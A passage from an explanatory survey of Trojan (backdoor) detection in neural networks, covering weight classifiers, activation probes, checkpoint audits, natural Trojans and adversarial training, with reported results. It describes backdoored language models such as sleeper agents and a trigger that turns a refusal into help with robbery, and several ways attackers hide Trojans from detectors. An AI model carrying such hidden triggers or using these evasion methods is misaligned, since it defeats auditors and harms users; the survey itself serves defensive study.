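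The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the model's warning. They found changes that produced the warning, but none had a recognisable connection to peanuts. They also tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in an unmodified model. One method found a direction related to Mars in only one of three layers, among several unrelated directions, and another method found none related to Mars.

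Qin and colleagues don't know whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or whether their methods were too weak. When they assumed the tester didn't know the target behaviour, the search failed even on the model that refused to discuss fruit.

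## Can a Trojan be found in a network's weights or internal activity?

A tester who has the checkpoint can use weight analysis, which looks for traces of a Trojan in the weights instead of searching for a trigger. One TrojAI detector took only about ten minutes to examine every network in a round. But weight analysis usually produces a suspicion score, not a trigger the tester can try. The tester can also run the network and look for signs of a Trojan in its outputs or internal activity.

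### Learning from many networks

Many detectors are ordinary classifiers for which each example is a whole network. To build one, the tester gathers many clean and Trojaned networks, turns each into a list of numbers, and trains the classifier to tell the two apart.

Two early versions took these numbers from the network's outputs. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained their own clean and Trojaned networks, called shadow models, for the same task as the suspect network. They varied the Trojans widely because a tester doesn't know which kind to expect. They fed the same ten inputs to every shadow model and trained a classifier on the outputs, using gradients to adjust the inputs to separate the two groups as well as possible. With clean data equal to only 2% of the suspect network's training set, the method averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.97.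 Against an attacker who knew the whole system, a version that chose part of the classifier at random scored about 0.90.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) used a similar method for image classifiers. It learns a few input patterns and classifies a network as clean or Trojaned by its response to them. They tested it on thousands of networks.

Other detectors use the weights. Reese and colleagues describe one that summarised each layer by statistics such as the mean and the largest weight, and by its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Its ROC-AUC was 0.99 in TrojAI's first round on malware detectors but 0.72 in the third. It scored 0.95 on language networks and 0.75 on networks that locate objects in images.

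*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) gives the networks' weights directly to a linear classifier. In the TrojAI version, the detector first tests how well each weight alone separates the clean networks from the Trojaned ones, and keeps the best 1,000. The classifier multiplies each of these weights by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. If the tester knows which public model the networks came from, they can first subtract that model's weights to leave only the changes.

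The same idea works for LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes that users download and add to a language model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and correctly classified every unseen adapter as clean or poisoned, across three families of models. However, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, they needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

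A detector that learns from examples may fail on Trojans unlike those examples. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) therefore uses no Trojaned examples. It compares the changes in a model with those in clean fine-tuned models, then gives a language model a one-page summary to judge.

### Putting the neurons in order

The neurons within a layer have no natural order. Suppose a network's output is 3h₁ + 5h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two neurons. If we swap the neurons and all their connections, the network computes the same function, but its list of output weights changes from (3, 5) to (5, 3). A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders.

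A classifier that has learned, for example, that the 17th weight tends to be large in Trojaned networks can fail on another network, where the neuron that does the same job may be 402nd. An attacker can also shuffle the neurons without affecting the Trojan.

The simplest remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size, so that (3, 5) and (5, 3) both become (3, 5). This loses information about which neurons each weight connects. Reese and colleagues report how sorting affected the linear classifier's ROC-AUC:

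| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

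Networks that start from different random weights have their neurons in unrelated orders, so sorting helps. Networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint mostly keep its order, so sorting them throws away useful information. The last three rows may overstate this harm, since the report's overall score for the same round is 0.99 with or without sorting. But sorting also lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81 in a round on question-answering networks.

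### Why the signal fades in large models

A larger network can spread a Trojan over more weights. Suppose a trigger has to raise the target's score by 5 through neurons that each output 1. With ten such neurons, each connection's weight has to change by 0.5, which may stand out. With 10,000, a change of 0.0005 each is enough, and ordinary training could easily produce differences of that size.

Detection also depends on how much spare capacity a network has. A network that uses nearly all its weights for its main task has little room for a Trojan, so adding one is likely to disturb the usual pattern. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* warns that signs of poisoning may be fundamentally hard to find in a network with far more capacity than its task requires.

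In TrojAI's tests, detection got worse as networks grew, but Reese and colleagues caution that size may not be the only cause. A larger network has more weights, so the classifier needs more example networks to avoid learning accidental patterns. Trojans are also easier to detect in some architectures than in others. The trend seems to continue in language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a method whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

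### Looking for an outlier in one network

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, found a way to test an image classifier for Trojans without comparing it to other networks. They look only at the last layer, which multiplies the features from earlier layers by each class's weights to calculate that class's score.

In most image classifiers, these features are never negative, so training on a picture of a cat raises the "cat" weights for the features present and lowers the other classes' weights for those features. Poisoned pictures come from every class but all have the target label, so training on them raises the target's weights for features of every class. The average of the target's weights should therefore end up unusually high.

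The test takes the average weight of each class and calculates

Q = (largest average − second-largest average) / (largest average − smallest average)

Suppose a network has eight classes with these averages:

−0.030, −0.026, −0.025, −0.021, −0.018, −0.015, −0.010, 0.040

The gap between the two highest values is 0.050 and the full range is 0.070, so Q is about 0.71. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the last class is a likely target.

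Fields and colleagues tried this on 174 Trojaned and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. With a suitable cut-off, the test missed 2% of the Trojans triggered by coloured patches and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean networks. It did worse on Trojans triggered by colour filters. According to the paper's text, it missed 2% of these at a false-positive rate of 9%, but the paper's table gives the miss rate as 16.3%. According to the table, missing fewer than 5% would mean flagging 44.6% of clean networks. Even so, the test found many filter Trojans that a search for small patches would probably miss.

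The reasoning applies only to triggers that work on every class. An attacker could also keep a clean network's last layer unchanged and train the Trojan into the earlier layers, so the last layer would show nothing unusual.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tries to read part of a language model's trigger from its weights. The tester needs the base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it. The method measures how strongly the changes in the suspect model's early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores reveal little about the trigger, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the model learns. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

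The method therefore compares each token's score in the suspect model with its scores in the clean models. Suppose one token scores 12 in the suspect model, and its clean scores average 11.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Another token scores 9, but its clean scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second token is more suspicious because its score is 8 standard deviations above its clean average, while the first token's is only 0.5 above.

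The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary Trojans in two small models. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method scored "ledger" highest among 49,152 tokens. But an adaptive attacker who penalised high scores during training hid the trigger in every case. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time, and the model lost no accuracy on clean inputs.

### Auditing edited checkpoints

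*Lazare, veni foras*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, also tested whether an auditor could detect its weight edits without a clean copy of the model. The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each checkpoint separately. The auditors had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model, but no information about the attack.

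| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

Astra never declared a checkpoint clean, but its abstentions are evidence that a checkpoint is clean. It abstained on nearly all the clean checkpoints and about a quarter of the edited ones, so an abstention reduces the odds that a checkpoint is edited to about 27% of what they were. A "clean" verdict from Opus reduces them only to about 44%, because Opus also gave that verdict to 47 edited checkpoints.

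Abstentions aren't always so useful. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on 22 checkpoints. The scanner labelled four of the five Trojaned checkpoints "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious", so it cleared none of them.

The Microsoft team also built a classifier that uses five features, each indicating whether some neuron in one late layer has weights with an unusual size or direction. Two of the features came from studying how language models had spotted the edits, and three came from knowledge of the attack. After training on 151 of the checkpoints, the classifier caught 32 of the 35 edited ones in the test set (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). Without the three features based on the attack, it still caught 32 but wrongly flagged 10 clean ones.

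All the edited checkpoints came from applying one family of edits to only three base models. The training and test sets probably both contained versions of each base model, while nearly all the clean checkpoints were other models. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise the three base models. Its results also give little evidence of how well it would detect Trojans planted by poisoning, which changes weights throughout a network.

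### What an alarm means when Trojans are rare

Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 has a Trojan, and this classifier works as well on these checkpoints as it did in the test. Out of 100,000 checkpoints, it would correctly flag about 91 of the 100 with a Trojan and wrongly flag about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the checkpoints it flags would have a Trojan.

In general, with p again for the share of checkpoints with a Trojan, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

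p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

With the same classifier, this share is about 9% if one checkpoint in 100 has a Trojan, and about 51% if one in ten does. A hub that scans every upload would get mostly false alarms, but the classifier could be useful to an investigator who already has good reason to suspect a particular file.

If one checkpoint in 1,000 has a Trojan, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real. A test on 31 clean checkpoints is far too small to establish such a rate. Three false alarms out of 31 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%. A tester would need to scan roughly 3,300 clean checkpoints without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.09%.

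Combining tests can make a positive result more reliable. If one checkpoint in 1,000 has a Trojan and Astra's results hold in general, about 7% of its "edited" verdicts would be correct. Among the checkpoints that the classifier also flagged, about 41% would have Trojans if the two tests made independent mistakes. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, since unusual but harmless weights could cause false positives in both. Searching the flagged models for a working trigger would be a better second step because it would provide a different kind of evidence.

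### Checking inputs as they arrive

Defenders can also monitor a network while it is in use. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with various other images and measures how much the predicted label varies. Blending usually changes the predicted label of a clean image, but if the image contains a strong trigger, the network may keep predicting the target label whatever else is in the picture.

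STRIP measures this variation by the entropy of the labels, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the share of the blended copies that receive each label. If the network gives the copies of a clean image four labels, in shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is about 1.85 bits. If every copy of another image gets the label "speed limit", the entropy is 0, and the system rejects the image. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends this approach beyond images.

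STRIP requires some clean data, but the tester doesn't need to know the trigger or examine the weights. However, it assumes that the trigger leads to the same label for every input. Xu and colleagues list STRIP among the methods that miss "all-to-all" Trojans, which might make a network label each digit as the next one up. The label then still varies with the rest of the picture.

STRIP also can't show that a network is free of Trojans before deployment, because it detects a Trojan only when someone uses the trigger. Fields and colleagues consider this kind of exposure unacceptable in sensitive applications. The risk is lower if the system waits for the check before acting on the label, but each check requires running the network many times.

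### Probes trained on known triggers

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a network's internal activity. To train one, the tester records the activity in a layer for two groups of inputs, then subtracts one group's average from the other's. Suppose the average is (3, 1) when the Trojan is active and (1, 1) when it isn't, so the difference is (2, 0). The probe multiplies each value in new activity by the matching number in the difference and adds the results, so (2.5, 4) scores 5 and (1.2, 6) scores 2.4. The higher score suggests an active Trojan.

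Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models, some with several Trojans. They knew every trigger and used it to make the training examples. In one version of the test, they added the trigger's last word to clean prompts so that the probes could not succeed by detecting that word alone. Probes on the model's initial representation of the text then did no better than guessing. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, which suggests that the model had detected the whole trigger by then.

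The results depended heavily on how the attacker trained the Trojan. When the target text directly followed the trigger, the best probe for each Trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998. When the target could appear anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. This is likely because the probes read the activity at the end of the trigger. At that point, the model is about to write the target in the first case but may not have started preparing it in the second. Both figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer.

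They also tried sparse autoencoders on a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully", using the harmless word "talkative" as a control. Even knowing the trigger, they could not identify a direction in the model's activity that belonged to the Trojan.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, had more success with models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some directions distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but removing a direction that detected a trigger often didn't stop the behaviour. In one set of runs, removing the selected directions reduced the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points. In another, the best direction also detected the German trigger with high accuracy, but removing the selected directions reduced the rate of switching by only 2 points.

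Finding a trace of a Trojan doesn't mean the tester has found the part to remove. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that restoring all the weights its method had examined left the Trojan's success rate at 97%.

### Methods that do not need the trigger

In 2024, Anthropic trained probes to detect prompts that activated the Trojans in its sleeper agents, the models from the safety-training experiments. The training didn't use the Trojans' triggers. It used generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" or "no". The difference in internal activity between the two answers distinguished prompts that activated the Trojan from prompts that didn't, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The method worked for models that wrote insecure code and for models that insulted the user.

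The question does contain a guess about the behaviour. A model that advertises an invented product, for instance, might not represent this as dangerous, and the probe could then miss it. The probe also can't raise an alarm until the trigger appears in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing a checkpoint before deployment.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed activation-matched fine-tuning to look for hidden behaviour before deployment. It uses a second model, called the anchor, which the tester believes is clean. The steps are:

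1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its internal activity.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activity on these prompts closely matches the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a larger set of prompts, and rank the prompts by how much the models' activity differs.

The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the Trojan, because the ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts with the trigger. They also tend to differ on related prompts, which can give the tester a clue.

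Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking by how close it came to the ideal order, with 1 for a perfect match. For the model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the score was 0.78, compared with an average of 0.18 for random orders. For a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed string, it was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random orders.

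A language model generated most of the prompts without information about the Trojans, but the researchers made the task somewhat easier by requesting a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. A person must still read the top-ranked prompts and decide whether they point to a Trojan, since some prompts would rank at the top even for a clean model. The method could also fail if the anchor has the same Trojan, because the two models might then behave alike on the trigger.

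If the tester has the model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, they can compare the two. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several methods of comparison on five Trojans in a model with 4 billion weights. Each method finds the main differences in the weights, internal activity or outputs, and translates them into a ranked list of words. If the Trojan makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

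The best method compares the weights, then estimates how later layers would turn each difference into words. In 11 of 12 tests, it ranked a word related to the Trojan's target behaviour in the top ten. But Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, and they describe this score as a way to compare methods rather than to detect Trojans.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it as highly in a control as in the Trojaned model. The method found a phrase that the model had learned to detect, but this didn't show that the phrase activated anything harmful.

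An attacker can hide a Trojan from the activity and output comparisons by training the Trojaned model to stay close to the base model on clean prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues report that a similar approach failed to hide Trojans from their method, probably because it examines prompts near the trigger, while the other comparisons use ordinary text.

Comparing weights still worked after this training, but shuffling the neurons defeated it, because the method then subtracted the weights of unrelated neurons from each other. Training only the parts of each layer that take in information from earlier layers also hid the Trojan, since the method examines the parts that pass information on. A tester could probably undo the shuffling by matching each neuron to the most similar one in the base model, but this wouldn't counter the selective training.

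## Can a test tell a planted Trojan from a flaw learned by accident?

Trigger inversion can also succeed on a network that nobody has tampered with, because universal perturbations behave much like triggers. A trigger-like weakness that a clean network learns by accident is called a natural Trojan.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural Trojans in 56 ordinary models from the internet. They took 20 published Trojan attacks and looked for a weakness of the same form as each. Every model had at least one, and the total was 315. An image classifier called VGG16 had a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, that sent 93.8% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class. A planted patch that they used for comparison covered 4.6%. A film review classifier changed its verdict from positive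 to negative on 90% of test reviews when they added the word "tomatoes". (The review site Rotten Tomatoes may have something to do with this.)

Tao and colleagues attribute the flaws mainly to the composition of the training data. They also report that existing Trojan scanners found at most 65 of the 315. But the total depends on what counts as a trigger. In one of their examples, a fixed function computes a different patch, in a different place, for each image. This is hard to distinguish from an ordinary adversarial attack, so a scanner that doesn't report it isn't obviously wrong.

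### Natural Trojans in the TrojAI networks

The TrojAI organisers looked for natural Trojans among the clean networks that detectors misclassified. They took each team's best detector in a round and counted a clean network as a candidate if at least half of these detectors misclassified it. According to Reese and colleagues' counts for the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean networks (7.3%) were candidates. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and 3% or less in the other three. Across the five rounds on text models, it was 8.2%.

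The definition starts from false positives, so these figures can't show that natural Trojans cause them. Teams with similar methods could all wrongly flag a network that has no exploitable weakness. The organisers therefore checked what the candidates had in common by comparing their settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean networks. In one round on review classifiers, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. Either networks learn bad shortcuts from those reviews, or the detectors simply worked badly on networks trained on them.

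The organisers also attacked the traffic-sign classifiers from the last image classification round. They optimised patches of three sizes against both clean and Trojaned networks, placing them either on the sign or in the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it, a similar share to the planted triggers.

Most patches worked about equally well on networks with and without Trojans. Only Trojaned networks had small patches on the sign with success rates above 80%, and in many of these cases the attack had rediscovered a planted trigger. When the attack started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of the patches above 80% gave the same wrong label as the trigger. Plain black and random noise patches did worse than optimised ones, so covering part of the sign doesn't explain the effect.

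The planted triggers worked nearly every time, so Reese and colleagues conclude that these triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. This seems too confident. Only one of the 108 clean networks in that round was a candidate, so there were hardly any false positives to explain. The networks had also undergone adversarial training, unlike the VGG16 model with the 22 × 22 patch. For each type of patch, the organisers made only five attempts per network, each from a randomly chosen class, so a scanner that tried every class might have found a stronger patch.

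The gap in success rates was much smaller for networks that locate objects in images. Accidental patches in clean networks could work more than 50% of the time, while the detector ODSCAN's imperfect reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also used the network's confidence in its answers to tell planted triggers from accidental ones.

### Shortcuts in photographs and text

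An attacker can exploit some natural weaknesses without a patch. Suppose a network learns that schools usually have a football pitch nearby. It may then mistake a military base with a pitch for a school, and an army that knew this could build a pitch to disguise its base.

Reese and colleagues propose a way to look for such shortcuts. Take all test images of one class and split them by some condition that shouldn't affect the label, such as the time of day. If the network gets a share p of the n images in one group wrong and a share p′ of the n′ images in the other, the score is

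S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p\* is the error rate for both groups together. With 60 errors in 100 images and 300 errors in 1,000, for example, S is about 6.1. If the condition made no difference, a score beyond 2 in either direction would come up only about 5% of the time.

Reese and colleagues tried this on a classifier of satellite photographs. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared photographs taken between 8 and 9 a.m. with the rest, and −15.5 for one band of longitude. Both are large, but they were the most extreme of many possible time windows and bands. The score also grows with the number of images. Ten times as many images with the same error rates would raise a score of 6.1 to about 19. Military facilities in one part of the world may also look different from those elsewhere, in which case the network's errors would have little to do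 with longitude itself. Reese and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and leave open whether networks with high scores also cause more false positives.

There is even less evidence for large language models. Reese and colleagues describe natural Trojans in these models as harmful behaviour caused by biases or accidental patterns in untampered data, and consider them harder to detect than planted ones. However, their experiments used deliberately poisoned models. In one, the word "CalatheaOrnata" turned a refusal to help rob a bank into enthusiastic agreement, and the answer drew heavily on the trigger. Two others had learned to be condescending after the words "thick" and "seriously". In tests with five prompts per trigger, attention to the trigger was higher in each poisoned model than in a clean one. An accidental trigger might have the same effect, which would make attention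 a poor guide to a trigger's origin.

### Comparing a trigger with the classes

Ex-Ray, a filter developed by one of the TrojAI teams, is designed to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a face recognition network distinguishes Alex from Brian only by their noses, and a scanner finds a patch that makes the network label every picture of Alex as Brian. If the patch affects the same neurons as Brian's nose, it probably mimics a real feature that distinguishes the two people. If it affects other neurons, someone may have planted it.

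Ex-Ray first looks for the neurons that distinguish two classes. These are the smallest set for which swapping activity between the classes makes the network give each class the other's label. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that distinguish pictures of Alex with the patch from pictures without it. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. In its developers' tests, the filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, ABS by 17–41% and another team's scanner by 2–15%.

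An attacker who knows about Ex-Ray could presumably choose a trigger that resembles the target class. The planted trigger would then activate the same neurons as the target class itself, and the filter would discard the trigger.

### Cassandra

The overlap between Trojans and adversarial examples can also help a tester. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Cassandra* that planting a Trojan moves the boundaries between classes, and that universal perturbations should reveal the change. Cassandra computes these perturbations for a network and uses them as a fingerprint, without trying to reconstruct the trigger.

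For each network, it makes one perturbation with a limit on the change to any pixel and another with a limit on the Euclidean distance. Each should change the label of at least 80% of the images. Cassandra then calculates the attack difficulty,

γ = E/S

where E is the total size of the perturbation and S is the share of images whose label changes. A perturbation of size 400 that changes 80% of the labels has a difficulty of 500, and one of size 300 that changes 90% has a difficulty of about 333. Zhang and colleagues expected Trojaned networks to have lower values.

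An image classifier summarises each perturbation as a whole. A smaller network summarises the 50 × 50 window where the perturbation is strongest, since that area might reflect the shape of a trigger. The final layer combines these summaries and γ for both kinds of perturbation and outputs the probability of a Trojan. Cassandra repeats this process with ten batches of clean images and averages the results.

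| Networks | Number | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 900 | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| Traffic signs, TrojAI round 0 | 200 | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| Traffic signs, TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 92.0% | 74.0% |

Each percentage is the share of networks that a method classified correctly. In round 0, Cassandra's accuracy fell to 85.0% without γ, which measures how easy a network is to fool, so a good part of its success came from that measure. When Zhang and colleagues trained Cassandra on digit networks with one type of trigger and tested it on digit networks with another type, it still classified at least 90% of them correctly.

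Neural Cleanse had a harder task than Cassandra because it doesn't learn from example networks. Cassandra's training and test networks also came from the same collections. A clean network from elsewhere that was unusually easy to fool would have a low γ, and Cassandra might well classify it as Trojaned.

### Comparing universal and single-image patches

In the same year, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, described a detector that needs only a few clean images per class and no example networks. For each class k, it works as follows:

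1. Find a single patch that changes the label of images from every other class but leaves images of class k alone. The search doesn't specify what the new label should be.
2. Take each image from the other classes separately, and find a patch that makes the network label that image k.
3. Add the two patches to separate copies of the image, and record the activity in one of the network's last layers for each copy.
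4. Measure how similar the two records are, and take the median over all the images.

If k is the target of a Trojan, both searches should find the same shortcut, so the activity should be similar. If k isn't a target, the universal patch won't necessarily push images towards k, and the single-image patches can each exploit a different weakness.

The detector measures similarity by the cosine, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 for activity patterns with the same proportions, such as (4, 0, 1) and (8, 0, 2). For (4, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0) it is 0. The detector flags a network if the median similarity for any class is above a threshold. The size of the patch doesn't matter, so a clean network with an unusually small patch should pass unless that patch also resembles the single-image ones.

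With a threshold of 0.7, the detector correctly classified 84 of 85 clean networks and 82 of 85 Trojaned ones. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse correctly classified 54 clean and 48 Trojaned. The detector's accuracy depends on the threshold, however, and for thresholds from 0.54 to 0.896, Wang and colleagues guarantee only that it correctly classifies more than 82% of clean networks and more than 76.5% of Trojaned ones.

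They also designed a version that needs no real images. It starts from random noise and alters a small part of it to make the neurons in one of the last layers as active as possible. In a Trojaned network, this tends to produce something like the trigger, often in a different colour or place, and the target's score jumps. On ten Trojaned and ten clean networks, the ROC-AUC was 0.99.

Both versions did worse when the Trojan was less reliable:

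| Attack success rate | ROC-AUC with a few images | ROC-AUC with no images |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Planted triggers are hard to recognise by their strength, because an attacker who can make many attempts may be content with a 30% success rate, and some accidental patches do better than that. The detector also can't distinguish a planted shortcut from one learned by accident. If a clean network has a strong enough natural Trojan, both searches should find it and the similarity should be high.

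### Does adversarial training help the attacker?

Adversarial training might seem a good way to get rid of accidental triggers and leave only the planted ones. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that it can make Trojans easier to plant. They added a small patch to training images of the target class without changing any labels, which is normally a weak attack. They then compared the Trojan's success rate after ordinary and adversarial training:

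| Dataset | 5% poisoned, ordinary | 5% poisoned, adversarial | 1% poisoned, ordinary | 1% poisoned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% | 8.4% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 0.6% | 20.8% |

Even a single-pixel trigger succeeded 69.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training. A training method that makes networks easier to certify had a similar effect.

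Weng and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network relies more on robust features, and that a bold patch that always appears with the same label is a very robust feature. Adversarial training also alters every image to make its usual features less helpful. The attackers in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* deliberately altered their poisoned images in this way, but here the developer's own training does it. Their explanation may be incomplete, because a fainter trigger that only removed the blue from a few pixels also benefited from adversarial training.

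The finding mainly concerns attacks in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled. When Weng and colleagues mislabelled them, the patch already worked 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet with ordinary training, which left little room for the success rate to rise. The conference's meta-review of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* similarly suggested that the paper should claim only that robust networks use different features and therefore more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the label.

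Adversarial training had a mixed effect on defences. Two methods that look for poisoned images before training caught about half of them in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 81.6% and 100% in the ordinary ones. A method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the network to ignore it did better after adversarial training, reducing the success rate of a complex watermark on CIFAR-10 to 1.2%, compared with 39.3% after ordinary training. But the poisoned images were mislabelled for the ordinary networks and correctly labelled for the adversarially trained ones, which could account for some of the difference.

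Later work suggests that the type of adversarial training matters. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that training on spatial adversarial examples, which change an image's geometry rather than its pixel values, gave notable protection against common patch triggers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) describes five studies, including Weng and colleagues' paper, as generally finding that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may make a network more vulnerable to Trojans.

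Adversarial training may also have made detection harder in TrojAI. The organisers used it partly to make Trojans easier to distinguish from adversarial examples, but the clean networks that fooled most detectors tended to have received more of it. In one image round, the perturbation budget for adversarial training was the only setting that distinguished these networks. There were only six of them in that round, however, and the pattern did not appear in every round. A separate analysis linked adversarial training to the best detector's performance on Trojaned networks in one image round and one text round, but the effect looked small.

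The Ex-Ray paper, on the other hand, attributes the many natural triggers in round 2 to the networks' lack of adversarial training. Only two of the round's 72 clean networks were candidates, perhaps because the best detectors had already filtered out natural triggers. So adversarial training may well remove many accidental triggers and still cause errors in a detector whose standard for a normal network comes from ordinary training.

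### Does the origin matter?

Tao and colleagues argue that natural and planted Trojans are equally dangerous, because an attacker can exploit either. To exploit a natural one, the attacker needs only a copy of the model and a few images, and doesn't have to poison anything. If the model is popular and public, anyone can search it for natural Trojans. On this view, a tester who finds a word that reverses a classifier's outputs should reject the classifier, whether or not someone planted the weakness.

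Reese and colleagues distinguish the two by mostly writing "natural vulnerability" instead of "natural Trojan", because "Trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. Intent changes the risk. A planted trigger means that at least one person already knows how to use it and went to some trouble to put it there. It is also a reason to distrust everything else from the same supplier, including parts of the network that passed every test. An accidental weakness is no reason for such distrust, and nobody may ever look for it.

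On whether to deploy a network, Tao and colleagues have the better argument, but their own results mean a tester can't simply reject every network with a natural Trojan. If all 56 ordinary models had one, none of them could be deployed. The tester needs a limit based on how often the pattern works, how conspicuous it is, and whether an attacker could get it into the input. The tester could also repair the network. Tao and colleagues report that retraining removed the weaknesses they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, and retraining doesn't require knowing where a weakness came from.

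The origin matters more when a buyer has to decide whether to warn other customers or stop using a supplier. A working trigger isn't enough evidence for either decision. If the buyer can get the training data, they can train a new network on it and try the same pattern. If the pattern works there too, the flaw probably comes from the data, and the buyer can look for images that contain the pattern and have suspicious labels. If it fails, someone may have altered the original weights, although the flaw could also be a quirk of one training run.

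The disagreement also affects how to read a false-positive rate. TrojAI and most other benchmarks count a detector as wrong when it flags a clean network, even if the detector has found a pattern that fools that network most of the time. A buyer worried about sabotage would call this a false alarm, but one worried about failures in use would want to know about the pattern. Detectors that report the pattern and its success rate, as well as a probability, would let each buyer decide whether it matters.

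## How well do Trojan detectors do in blind trials?

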